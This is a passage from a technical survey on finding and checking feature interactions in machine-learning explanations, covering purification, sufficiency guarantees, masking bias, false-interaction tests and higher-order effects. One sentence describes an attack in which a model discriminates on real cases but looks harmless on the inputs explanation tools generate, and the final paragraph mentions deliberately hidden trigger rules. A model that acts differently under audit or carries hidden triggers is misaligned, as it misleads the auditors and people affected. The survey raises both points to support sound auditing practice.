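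When features are correlated, a surrogate can also match the model's output by relying on a feature the model ignores. Suppose f = x₁x₂, and a third feature x₃, which the model ignores, is nearly equal to x₁x₂ in every row. At order one, MID attributes almost all of the output to x₃, and U is close to zero. The analyst could discover the mistake by changing x₃ alone and rerunning the black box, since the output would stay the same.

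### Purifying fitted pairs

MID builds hierarchical orthogonality into the fit, but many GA²Ms do not, so the same model can have several different sets of curves and surfaces. Suppose a model has a constant of zero, no main effects and the following table for a pair of yes/no features:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 3 | 6 |

Read literally, this model consists entirely of an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues repair such tables by moving everything that a single feature can explain into the main effects, a step they call purification. With four equally common combinations, it works as follows:

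1. The row averages are 1.5 and 4.5. Subtracting them from the rows and adding them to the main effect of x₁ leaves [−0.5, 0.5; −1.5, 1.5].
2. The column averages are now −1 and 1. Moving them to the main effect of x₂ leaves [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].
3. The main effect of x₁ has an average of 3. Moving this to the constant leaves −1.5 and 1.5.

The purified model has a constant of 3, main effects of ±1.5 for x₁ and ±1 for x₂, and an interaction of ±0.5. All four predictions are unchanged, but the interaction now accounts for only 7% of the variance. For larger groups of features, the algorithm starts with the highest-order terms and moves their averages down one order at a time.

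One pass is enough here because removing the column averages leaves the row averages at zero, but this is no longer true if the features are correlated. Suppose the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the data and the other two 10% each. The weighted row averages are 1.2 and 5.4, and removing them leaves [−0.2, 0.8; −2.4, 0.6]. The weighted column averages are then −0.64 and 0.64. Removing these too gives [0.44, 0.16; −1.76, −0.04], whose weighted row averages are 0.384 and −0.384 instead of zero.

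Subtracting the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again because the two columns weight the rows differently. Each further pass shrinks the leftover averages to 36% of their previous size, and the table converges to [0.2, −0.8; −0.8, 0.2]. If the features are independent, one pass is enough, even when some values are more common than others. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, and in their simulations the first pass moved almost everything that needed to move.

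The analyst still has to choose the weights, which matter as much here as in the earlier COMPAS example. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, training-data frequencies and a mixture of the two. The frequencies are the natural choice for describing typical predictions, but they leave the split arbitrary for combinations that never occur in the data.

Purification matters most for models that do not favour main effects during training. In the COMPAS data, many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those of other additive models. After purification, trees with two levels of splits agreed much better with the other models. EBMs changed less because they fit main effects first, but purification still noticeably altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of deaths in intensive care. Blood urea nitrogen is a measure of kidney function, and it took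 part in many of the model's interactions. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals, which suggests that the pair terms had contained noise.

### Explanations with guarantees

A low-order model can also make it easier to prove something about a prediction. Refaeli and colleagues study provably sufficient explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee the model's decision. As long as those features keep their current values, no change in the others within a stated range can reverse the decision. The aim is to find the smallest such set.

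Finding a smallest sufficient explanation is manageable when a model has only main effects. Suppose a loan applicant's score is 5 and the decision changes below zero. A verification program calculates how far the score could fall if each of the four features varied by itself, and finds falls of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These falls add up, so the first two features can vary together without changing the decision, but letting the third or fourth vary too could lower the score by more than 5. The third and fourth features are therefore a smallest sufficient explanation. The number of verification queries grows linearly with the number of features.

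Interactions complicate this because how much one feature can lower the output depends on which others are free to vary. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, for models with interactions of some fixed order, finding the smallest explanation is as hard as it is for general neural networks. Under standard assumptions, the number of verification queries then grows exponentially in the worst case, and each query is also a hard problem. The theorem does not specify the order, so it does not show whether pairwise interactions alone make the problem this hard.

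The number of queries stays linear in at least two cases. In the first, explanations must meet a stricter requirement, strong sufficiency, which takes the worst values of the free features separately for each component. Suppose x₂ appears in two components, which contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can vary. Strong sufficiency adds the two worst values to get −4 and requires x₂ to stay fixed. It never gives a false guarantee, but its explanations can be larger than necessary. On California housing, they averaged 1.57 features, compared with a true minimum of 1.26.

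The second case needs no stricter requirement, but the interactions must be sparse. The method merges groups that share a feature, including groups linked only through a chain of others. If every merged group is small, the method can analyse each one separately and still find the smallest explanation for the original model.

Refaeli and colleagues turned the bike-sharing data into a classification task with 12 features. The table shows their results for sparse models of increasing order.

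| Order | Largest merged group | Accuracy | Average explanation | Average time | Finished within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 features | 0.9163 | 2.82 features | 243 s | essentially all |
| 3 | 5 features | 0.9180 | 2.90 features | 914 s | essentially all |
| 4 | 6 features | 0.9295 | – | – | 31.8% |

The order-four averages are missing because only 1,096 of the 3,450 cases finished, and those were probably the easier ones. The accuracy gain from order two to order three is about six of the 3,476 test rows, so it could easily be chance. A model with all pairs reached 0.9232, higher than the sparse model with triples. Order four may bring a real improvement, but the largest merged group also grew, so order alone may not explain it.

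These guarantees cover only small changes. In the main tests, each numerical feature could move by at most 0.1 standard deviations. On a heart-disease dataset, letting features take any value in the training range increased the average size of a strongly sufficient explanation from 29% to 61% of the features.

Refaeli and colleagues also combined this approach with interaction detection. They trained an ordinary neural network, found its important interactions with a procedure based on Archipelago, and built a sparse additive model from the merged groups of interacting features. On two small medical datasets, no merged group had more than four features, and the method found an explanation for every patient. Compared with the original networks, the additive models classified four fewer patients correctly on one dataset (out of 154) and two fewer on the other (out of 61). The guarantees cover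 only the additive models, not the original networks.

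## Checking a reported interaction

Most of the methods described so far return a ranked list of interactions even when the model has none. An analyst should run the following checks in order, starting with those that need few new model runs.

### Sampling error

Suppose an analyst estimates a contrast among s features from N outputs, split evenly over the 2^s combinations of known and removed features. Within each combination, the outputs vary with standard deviation σ, perhaps because the analyst masks the other features at random or because a language model samples its answers. Each combination has N/2^s outputs, so its average has variance σ²·2^s/N. The contrast adds and subtracts 2^s such averages. If their errors are independent, the variances add up to σ²·4^s/N, and the standard error is

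σ · 2^s / √N.

With σ = 0.5 and N = 400, the standard error is 0.1 for a pair and 0.8 for a group of five. A score of 0.6 is strong evidence of an interaction for the pair, but for the group of five it is less than one standard error and could easily be noise. Each extra feature doubles the standard error, so keeping it the same requires four times as many outputs. For the group of five, a standard error of 0.1 requires 25,600 outputs.

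Using the same random mask of the other features for every combination helps because it cancels any effect the combinations share. The analyst computes one contrast per mask and gets the standard error from the spread of those contrasts.

A long list also contains chance findings. If none of 4,950 pairs interacted and the errors were normally distributed, about 225 scores would still be more than two standard errors from zero. A threshold of about 4.4 standard errors is needed to keep the chance of any false finding below 5%.

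Groups with little data are the most likely to have large raw scores by chance. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) audited how language models rate fictional people with different combinations of identities, such as gender and religion. The number of people per combination varied more than twentyfold, so the standard errors of the averages varied more than fourfold. The researchers therefore standardised the scores before comparing them.

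### Fit on new masks

The analyst next checks whether the explanation predicts outputs for masks not used to fit it. They compute R² on these masks for both the full explanation and a main-effects-only version refitted to the same data. If the two values are about equal, the interactions add little. Some test masks should remove only one or two features, because random masks usually remove about half.

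A high total R² is weak evidence that any one interaction is correct. In the example with four equally common kinds of house, the interaction is ±5 and the variance of the prices is 1,325. An explanation with the right main effects but the wrong sign on the interaction is off by 10 on every price but still has an R² of 0.92. The error is visible here because the main effects alone reach 0.98. In an explanation with dozens of interactions, the correct ones can keep R² high enough to hide a wrong one. The analyst should therefore drop each important interaction in turn, refit the rest and record how much R² falls.

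Even an interaction that improves the fit may be false. In simulations with 50 features and three pairs that truly interacted, *Beyond Interaction Scores* used FAST to rank the pairs and validation error to decide how many to keep. It found all three true pairs, but it kept 20 pairs in every run, the maximum allowed. In 83% of the false pairs, the pair term helped to fit the part of a feature's main effect that the main-effect terms had missed. Fitting the main effects more flexibly before adding pairs reduces this risk.

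### Planted interactions

An analyst can test a method on a function whose interactions are known, and then on a model trained on that function's outputs. Oh found every interaction in tests on the functions themselves, but in tests on trained models only 86% to 91% of the top-ranked pairs were correct. Errors that appear only in the second test may come from the model, which can learn something different from the function.

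A combination of identities can differ more from the average than either identity does alone even when their effects simply add, but many audits report this as an interaction. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above average on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average across the two scores, farther than either identity alone.

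To measure how often this misleads auditors, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from the real answers of language models. They kept each identity's own effect and gave the rest of each answer a random sign, which removes the interactions. The usual criterion, tested against data with shuffled identity labels, still flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations per dataset. Their method, which measures the distance from the additive prediction and tests it against data that keep the main effects, flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted interactions, their method recovered 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual criterion with the same test.

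Rounding the answers caused more false alarms. Additive scores of 2.4, 2.7, 2.7 and 3.0 have a contrast of 0, but they round to 2, 3, 3 and 3, which gives a contrast of 3 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −1. On rounded data with no planted interactions, the new method flagged at least one combination in 20% of datasets, and all but one of the published alternatives did so in more than 96%.

*Beyond Interaction Scores* compared several methods for choosing which feature pairs to keep. Its own method, LENS, checks whether a second model reproduces each interaction. DIAMOND gives every feature an artificial copy with no link to the target and keeps the pairs that outperform the copies. The table shows averages over 20 runs with 50 features.

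| Method | Runs with a false pair when there are no interactions | False share of the list when there are three true pairs | True pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| H-statistic with 100 refits | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| FAST with validation error | 30% | 85% | 100% |

Most of the H-statistic's false pairs joined two irrelevant features, which is the denominator problem described earlier. LENS avoids false pairs partly by ignoring weak interactions. On ten standard test functions, it reported no false pairs but found only 62% of the true ones. Most of the pairs it missed changed the predictions by less than 2% of the predictions' spread.

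### ORACLE: recovery and stability across networks

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods rank the strongest interacting pairs of features correctly and whether the ranking holds for a second network trained on the same task. Its own method divides each feature's range into bins and fits a table of main effects and pairwise interactions to the network's outputs. The paper compares it with five methods based on Shapley values. On the paper's ranking score, 1 means the top five pairs are in the right order.

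| Data | ORACLE, same network | Shapley-based, same network | ORACLE, other network | Shapley-based, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ±1 features, planted pairs | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.91 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.99 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.60–0.92 |
| Image features from ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
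| Text features from BERT | 0.81 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75 | 0.76–0.84 |

Only the first dataset has planted interactions. For the others, the "true" strengths come from applying the conditional formula to the network. This favours ORACLE, which approximates the same quantity. As shown earlier, that formula is also unreliable for correlated features. The airfoil result is uncertain too. The 95% interval is 0.69 to 1.00 for ORACLE and 0.59 to 1.00 for KernelSHAP-IQ, although the paper describes ORACLE's intervals as consistently higher.

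The maps were less accurate than the rankings. Kim and colleagues compared the strongest tenth of the cells in each estimated map with the strongest tenth in the true one. The overlap for ORACLE was 0.20 on the airfoil data and 0.36 on the robot arm, where 1 is a perfect match. The other methods did worse. A method can therefore identify the right pair of features but be wrong about where in the data their interaction is strongest.

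### Unnatural masked inputs

None of these checks tests whether the masked inputs resemble the model's training data. A photograph with black patches or a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in it, so the output may be an artifact of the masking. A high R² on new masks does not rule this out, because those inputs are just as unnatural.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Researchers call such a systematic shift missingness bias. An analyst can measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on masked inputs.

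The bias varies with the share of features removed, which can create false interactions. Suppose a model's log-odds are additive, but removing k features also lowers them by 0.1k². For any pair, with k other features removed, the contrast is

−0.1 · [k² − 2(k + 1)² + (k + 2)²] = −0.2.

Every pair then scores −0.2, including pairs of irrelevant words. A simple control is to score pairs that should not matter, such as two patches of empty background.

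Evidence is mixed on how much the masking rule matters. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that vision transformers classified correctly when they discarded the masked patches, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network that has to process the blank areas, misclassified them. For CLIP, however, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compared deleting words, hiding them from the model's attention and replacing them with another token. Switching from the default rule, under which a score for recognising interactions was between 0.84 and 0.90, changed that score by at most 0.05. The scores are averages, so individual explanations may have changed more.

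*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that replacing a word with a mask token avoids unnatural inputs. This claim is more plausible for models like DistilBERT, which saw mask tokens in training, than for most models that generate text.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by fitting a linear correction to the model's class scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones. The correction works best when fitted separately for each fraction of features removed. They tested it on single-feature explanations. Separate corrections could create or hide an interaction, because the cells of a contrast have different numbers of features removed.

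It is safer to repeat the strongest findings under two or three masking rules and then confirm them on natural inputs, as the synonym test did for the trolley problem. Rahul and colleagues confirmed an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 open models by comparing descriptions that differed only in their identity labels. The interactions stayed largely in the same places when the prompts were reworded, but their signs depended on the wording, so an analyst should try several wordings before reporting a sign.

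Natural inputs also protect against deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves harmlessly on the unusual inputs that KernelSHAP generates.

### Agreement between methods

If two methods give different results, they may be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend confirming that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their removal rules and baselines, and finally checking each against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these steps. For interactions, the index and the maximum order must also match.

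Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to how methods count interactions and how they replace removed features. Their example is

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄,

where x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1. The average of x₁ is zero. With marginal removal, the pure effect of x₁ is zero because the positive and negative values of x₂ cancel, but its full effect is 3x₁x₂. For x₄, marginal removal gives 2x₄, and conditional removal adds the value of x₃ that x₄ predicts.

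Within the region where x₂ = 1, the pure and full effects of x₁ are both 3x₁. Similarly, fixing x₃ makes the pure and full effects of x₄ equal. GRANITE searches for such regions with a decision tree, as GADGET does, but chooses the splits that most reduce the difference between two given explanations. For pure and full effects under marginal removal, this amounts to reducing the spread that GADGET measures.

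Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on three kinds of models that predict bicycle rentals. After three levels of splits, 3% to 4% of the original disagreement remained between pure and full effects on single predictions, and 11% to 16% remained for marginal and conditional versions of the pure effects. Removing smooth interactions may take many regions, so GRANITE can also keep pairwise interactions and split only to remove interactions among three or more features. With this option, it split the rental data by working day and left an interaction between hour and temperature that a reader can plot.

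Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Oh points out that they can agree without either being faithful to the model. For example, if both use the same masked inputs, they will reproduce the same artefacts.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for single-feature explanations, which they do not present as an established standard. These items also matter for interactions:

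- the model, the output and its scale;
- what counts as a feature, including any grouping;
- the baseline or reference data, and the removal rule;
- the sampling design, number of model runs, random seeds and uncertainty;
- a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the analyst randomises the model's weights;
- a measure of fit and a measure of stability;
- known problems that apply, such as strongly correlated features.

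A report on interactions should include the index, the maximum order and the held-out R² with and without interactions. For each pair it discusses, it should also give the four outputs used to compute the contrast.

### From the model to the world

An interaction can pass all these checks and still exist only in the model. Kim and colleagues warn against presenting interaction maps as causal evidence, especially in areas such as healthcare and policy.

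Training a second model on separate data can expose patterns that the first learned from noise. In a model of French car-insurance claims, *Beyond Interaction Scores* found that the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern. The size of the reproduced pattern also matters, because two models can share the same tiny artefacts. In simulations with 1,225 pairs of features and no true interactions, a rule without a fixed minimum size still kept an average of 403 pairs when applied to neural networks.

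False interactions caused by correlated features can survive replication. In another simulation, the target contained the product of two features, and the data also included a noisy copy of each. With boosted trees, LENS reported the true pair and two false ones in 19 of 20 runs, because both models had learned to use the copies. To find out which pair actually affects the outcome, a scientist would need an experiment that varies the features independently, as the factorial trials at Rothamsted did.

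## What is missed when only small groups of features are examined

The checks in the previous section apply to interactions that an analysis has reported. If ten features act together and the analysis covers only pairs, the ten-way interaction has no score to check. How much this matters depends on the model, the masks and whether the analyst cares about typical inputs or every input.

### Parity and the all-present rule

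Let three independent features each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. Once two of the features are known, the third is still equally likely to make the count odd or even, and the average stays at 0.5. Partial dependence is therefore flat for every feature and every pair. All the main effects and pairs are zero, and the triple has all the variance. (The product of three ±1 features, which defeated the search by pairwise H-statistics, is the same function on another scale.)

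A pairwise surrogate of this model has an R² of zero, so the failure is at least visible. The failure also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If each feature is 1 in 90% of rows, the main effects account for 60% of the variance, the pairwise interactions for 34% and the three-way interaction for only 6%.

The second function outputs 1 only if k particular features are all present. A formula from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, gives the variance of its components. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the component for a group of j features has variance

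[p(1 − p)]^j · D²,

where D is the group's contrast averaged over the other features. For the all-present rule, the contrast is 1 when the other k − j features are all present and 0 otherwise, so D = p^(k−j). With p = 1/2, the variance is (1/4)^j · (1/4)^(k−j) = (1/4)^k, whatever the size of the group. There are 2^k − 1 non-empty groups, of which k are single features and k(k − 1)/2 are pairs. Orders one and two together therefore have a share of

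(k + k(k − 1)/2) / (2^k − 1).

This is 6/7 or 86% for k = 3, 15/31 or 48% for k = 5, and 55/1,023 or 5% for k = 10.

### Masks that never contain the whole group

Allowing larger groups does not help if no mask keeps all the words in a group. A random half-mask keeps ten given words about once in 1,024 tries, so 5,000 masks include the full group about five times. If a rule needs 20 words, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 half-masks keeps them all, and then every recorded output is the same. Testing the explanation on new half-masks would not reveal the problem.

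Masks that keep 90% of the words keep all ten words of a given group about 35% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of mask for the all-present rule, using the best formula with main effects and pairs. The true output for the intact input is 1.

| Size of group | Masks that keep the whole group: half / 90% | R² at order two: half / 90% | Predicted output for the intact input: half / 90% |
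|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% / 73% | 0.86 / 0.996 | 0.88 / 0.999 |
| 5 | 3.1% / 59% | 0.48 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1% / 35% | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.93 |

When masks keep 90% of the words, a pairwise formula fits even the ten-word rule closely, because most masks that remove any of the ten words remove only one or two. The formula is accurate only near the intact input. With all ten words removed, it predicts 12.6 instead of 0.

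Masks that keep each word with 90% probability also miss some interactions. If a model outputs 1 when any of ten words is present, the output changes only when a mask removes all ten, which these masks do about once in ten billion tries. Mixing masks with different removal rates and reporting R² separately for each rate is therefore safer.

### Why a search needs assumptions

No choice of masks solves the problem for every value function. Suppose v is 1 for a single unknown set of features and 0 for all others. Each query that returns 0 rules out only the set it tested, so the chance of having found the exception after q queries is q/2ⁿ. For 100 features, trying every set at a billion queries a second would take about 40 trillion years. Butler and colleagues therefore describe the learning problem as exponentially hard without further assumptions. The search methods in this field rely on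 three such assumptions.

*Low order* means fewer unknowns, so fewer model runs are needed. If interactions among three or more features don't matter, 5,051 well-chosen runs are enough for 100 features.

*Sparsity* means that only a few coefficients are large, but these can be any of the coefficients. It lets SPEX work with a few hundred bins. SPEX assumes low order only so that it can use fewer shifts to identify the group in each bin. Kang and colleagues set the decoder's limit at five because most of the groups they found were smaller. Using one shift per word instead would take 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568 masks for 100 words, about two and a half times the usual number, and could identify a group of any size if noise did not change the signs.

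*Hierarchy*, the assumption that a group of features has a large coefficient only if each feature in it also has one individually, reduces the number of groups to check. If only ten of 100 features have large coefficients, 45 of the 4,950 pairs and 120 of the 161,700 triples remain.

Whether a function meets these assumptions depends on which coefficients the analyst uses. The Möbius coefficients in the table use the absence of all features as the baseline, and the table omits the constant.

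| Function of k features | Coefficients | Number that are non-zero | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fourier | 1, of order k | no |
| Parity | Möbius | 2^k − 1, larger at higher orders | yes |
| All present | Fourier | 2^k − 1, all the same size | yes |
| All present | Möbius | 1, of order k | no |

Neither function is low-order when k is large. SPEX and ProxySPEX use the Fourier representation, in which parity is as sparse as possible but has no hierarchy. The all-present rule has perfect hierarchy but becomes less sparse as k grows. With k = 10, it has about a thousand equally small coefficients, too many for SPEX to separate with 256 bins.

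Boosted trees have difficulty fitting parity. When the parity involves three features, a tree's first two splits gain nothing on average, so it chooses them by chance. With 100 features, the chance that both splits use features from the right three is about 0.06%. Butler and colleagues simulated a harder case, a sum of ten parities with five features each. Boosted trees fitted this function poorly, but they did far better than the lasso, random forests and neural networks when it also included terms for every smaller group of features within each parity.

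### Do trained models have few interactions?

Real models are not arbitrary functions, and several theoretical results suggest that training favours simple ones. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few sizeable Möbius coefficients if it meets three conditions:

1. No group of more than M features has a non-zero coefficient.
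2. The average output, measured from the fully masked input, never falls as the number of known features rises.
3. With m′ features known, the average output is at least (m′/m)^p times what it is with m known, for m′ ≤ m and some constant p.

The number of coefficients of a given order above a threshold τ then grows roughly as n^p/(τ|η|), where η is the sum of the effects of that order divided by the sum of their absolute values. If positive and negative effects nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the bound is weak.

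Ren and colleagues tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each as features. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. On average, only about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 coefficients were larger than 5% of the largest one, well below the theoretical bounds of about 180 to 290.

This is good evidence of sparsity among ten words, but the theorem cannot show that order is low, because its first condition assumes a maximum order, M. In the tests, M was 9, so the condition excluded only the group of all ten words. Separate measurements did show that high-order coefficients were close to zero, but results for ten words are weak evidence about a prompt with hundreds. The small coefficients could also matter together. If about 970 of them were each just below the threshold of 5% of the largest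 coefficient and did not cancel, they would add up to 48 times the largest.

The third condition excludes much of what an auditor might worry about. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) states that it rules out models whose output is dominated by dense, extremely high-order interactions. The condition also excludes the all-present rule, whose average output is zero until at least k features are known. Parity violates the second condition. Ren and colleagues list it among the exceptions, along with periodic functions, noisy outputs and "or" rules over many features, but consider parity untypical of classification.

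Later work deals with the "or" rules by fitting "and" and "or" interactions together. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that very few combinations have significant effects, and acknowledges that its fitting objective encourages sparsity. A short list of interactions found this way can still be a correct description if it predicts the outputs on all masks, but it may not be the only one. The paper uses only the ten image regions with the strongest average activation as features, so it also cannot show how many interactions there would be among all the regions.

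### Sensitivity in transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, make a different argument, about what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can easily learn. They study average sensitivity, which for yes/no outputs is the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. It is n for the parity of n bits and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. They prove that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny changes to its weights substantially change its outputs on long inputs. Training is unlikely to settle on such weights.

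Their experiments are consistent with this. When they trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the parity models became more fragile as length increased, while models of three less sensitive functions stayed far more stable. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible inputs of random ten-bit functions. The models filled in the missing outputs with a less sensitive function than the true one.

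Sensitivity is related to order by

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · F(S)², summed over all groups S.

Dividing it by the variance gives the average order of the groups, weighted by their variance. This is 3 for three-feature parity and about 5 for the all-present rule with ten features. An analyst can estimate it without searching for groups, by running the model on random half-masks and on the n masks that differ from each by one feature. If the average order is 1.2, at most 10% of the variance can lie above order two, because every group there has an order of at least 3, which is 2 above the minimum of 1. Noise in the outputs makes the estimate too high, and rare effects can be missed if too few masks are used.

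The theorem allows many interactions that matter in practice. It restricts functions whose order grows with the length of the input, so it does not restrict the parity of five words in a 1,000-word prompt, and Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn such sparse parities well. The bias is also against functions whose output changes often, so it does not work against the all-present rule with ten features, which has an average sensitivity of only 0.02.

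The proof covers transformers that read the whole input at once and return a single value. If a model writes out intermediate steps, each step can have low sensitivity even when the final answer depends on every bit. Hahn and Rofin found that a transformer trained to compute parity with intermediate steps remained stable at lengths of around 300. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can therefore avoid this obstacle when combining many parts of a prompt.

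### Learning large groups through smaller ones

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, study which functions of a few features a two-layer network can learn with an amount of data proportional to the total number of features. The network can learn such a function only if the groups of features in it can be ordered so that each group adds at most one new feature. This condition is also sufficient, apart from rare exceptions. For ±1 features, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets the condition, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not.

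The amount of data needed to learn a function that introduces three new features at once is conjectured to grow as the number of features to the power 1.5. With 1,000 features, that is about 32 times as much data as linear growth would require, ignoring constants. A model with enough data could still learn the interaction among the three features.

This result supports hierarchy, which fits Butler and colleagues often finding smaller groups alongside large ones, but it does not support stopping at pairs. A staircase that continues up to the product of ten features, with equal weight on every term, meets the condition, yet orders one and two explain only 20% of its variance. Abbe and colleagues expect that deeper networks will learn some functions of many features with small steps more easily than functions of fewer features with larger steps.

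### Measured effects beyond pairs

Results are mixed on how much is missed. Main effects and pairs reproduced well most of the tabular models in the section on correlated inputs, and larger groups added little accuracy to the additive models for bicycle rentals.

Ma and colleagues provide recent evidence from features inside language models. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations as sums of learned directions. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and measured a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, predictions from main effects alone had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the actual outputs on new subsets. Adding pairwise interactions raised the average to 0.996.

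Main effects and pairs together fit much less well when the researchers added 16 published directions to steer Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 1,400 difficult questions. Main effects alone left 64% of the variance on new combinations unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. Part of that 39% is fitting error. If the unexplained variance behaved like independent noise, fitting 137 coefficients to 512 combinations would inflate it by roughly a third, so larger groups probably account for somewhat under 30% of the variance.

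The result also depends on how the features are defined. When Ma and colleagues described the same activations with randomly rotated directions, interactions became stronger in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in one model, the share that main effects could not explain rose from 2% to 12%. An analyst who finds many high-order interactions may therefore be able to reduce them by choosing better features, such as phrases instead of words.

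Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, study a task whose answer depends on three words in the prompt. For example, given that the time from January to March is the same as the time from May to some other month, the model has to answer July. They varied the months and used functional ANOVA to split the model's internal activations into components. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the three-way component after layer 17 sharply reduced accuracy. Keeping only that component and the average gave higher accuracy than leaving the model unmodified. They repeated the analysis on six other models and on hours, weekdays and musical notes, though not every model could be tested on hours.

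In this task, the apparent order depends on the removal rule. If an analyst replaces months at random, knowing any two of the three leaves all twelve answers equally likely. For a model that always answers correctly, orders one and two therefore explain none of the variance in the probability of any particular answer, as with parity. If the analyst instead masks months, and the model gives the answer only when all three are visible, the output follows the all-present rule, and orders one and two explain 86% of the variance.

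In the SPEX tests on language models, groups of four also explained much more than pairs on short HotpotQA prompts, and the altered trolley problem produced a four-word interaction. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured how strongly pairs of features interact when different numbers of other features are known. Across many kinds of network, the interactions were stronger when few or many other features were known than when an intermediate number were. If no interaction involved more than two features, each pair would interact equally strongly whichever other features were known, so this pattern requires interactions among larger groups. It does not show how much of the variance those larger groups explain.

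Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) explains that higher-order epistasis can make a beneficial mutation harmful when other mutations are present, which pairwise effects alone cannot predict. According to *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), Tsui and Aghazadeh recovered higher-order interactions from the outputs of the protein model ESM-2. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) says that a model of gene regulation can make good pairwise predictions without capturing the cooperative mechanism behind them.

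Such interactions can exist without dominating. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX to analyse scores for generated proteins, with a budget of 100,000 and a maximum order of five. A few coefficients were enough for a high R², and most of the variance was at the lower orders. The search could not identify groups larger than five, but the high R² means that they could have only a small effect on average.

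### A small average loss and a large error on one input

Suppose a language model scores a prompt by adding up single-word effects, whose sum has a standard deviation of 1 over half-masks, and subtracting 5 if ten other words are all present. An explanation that captures the single-word effects but leaves out the subtraction is wrong for one mask in 1,024, so its mean squared error is 25/1,024, or about 0.024, and its R² is about 0.98. But the full prompt contains all ten words, so the explanation is off by 5 on the prompt it is meant to explain.

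Half-masks rarely contain a large group, but the intact input contains every group. An analyst should therefore compare the explanation's prediction for the intact input with the real output, which takes one model run. Removing one word at a time from the intact prompt takes n more runs. In this example, removing any of the ten words raises the score by 5, apart from the small effects of other words. Removing two of them together also raises it by 5, not 10, which suggests they belong to one group. The analyst can then mask everything else to check that the ten words are enough to produce the effect.

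Restoring one word at a time to a fully masked prompt finds the opposite kind of rule, in which any one of ten words is enough. Neither test finds the rule that needs three of five warning signs, and Archipelago missed it too. Finding it requires masks with intermediate removal rates.

Across a whole dataset, a low-order surrogate can likewise fit typical rows well and fail on rare ones. If a rule affects one row in 10,000, a test set of 2,000 rows has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. The surrogate could then have an R² of 1 on the test set and still be wrong about every person the rule affects. Adding rows from the affected subgroup helps if the analyst knows which subgroup that is. If someone has deliberately hidden a rule that responds to an unknown combination of features, and no available input triggers it, finding it with queries alone requires the exponential search described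 above.
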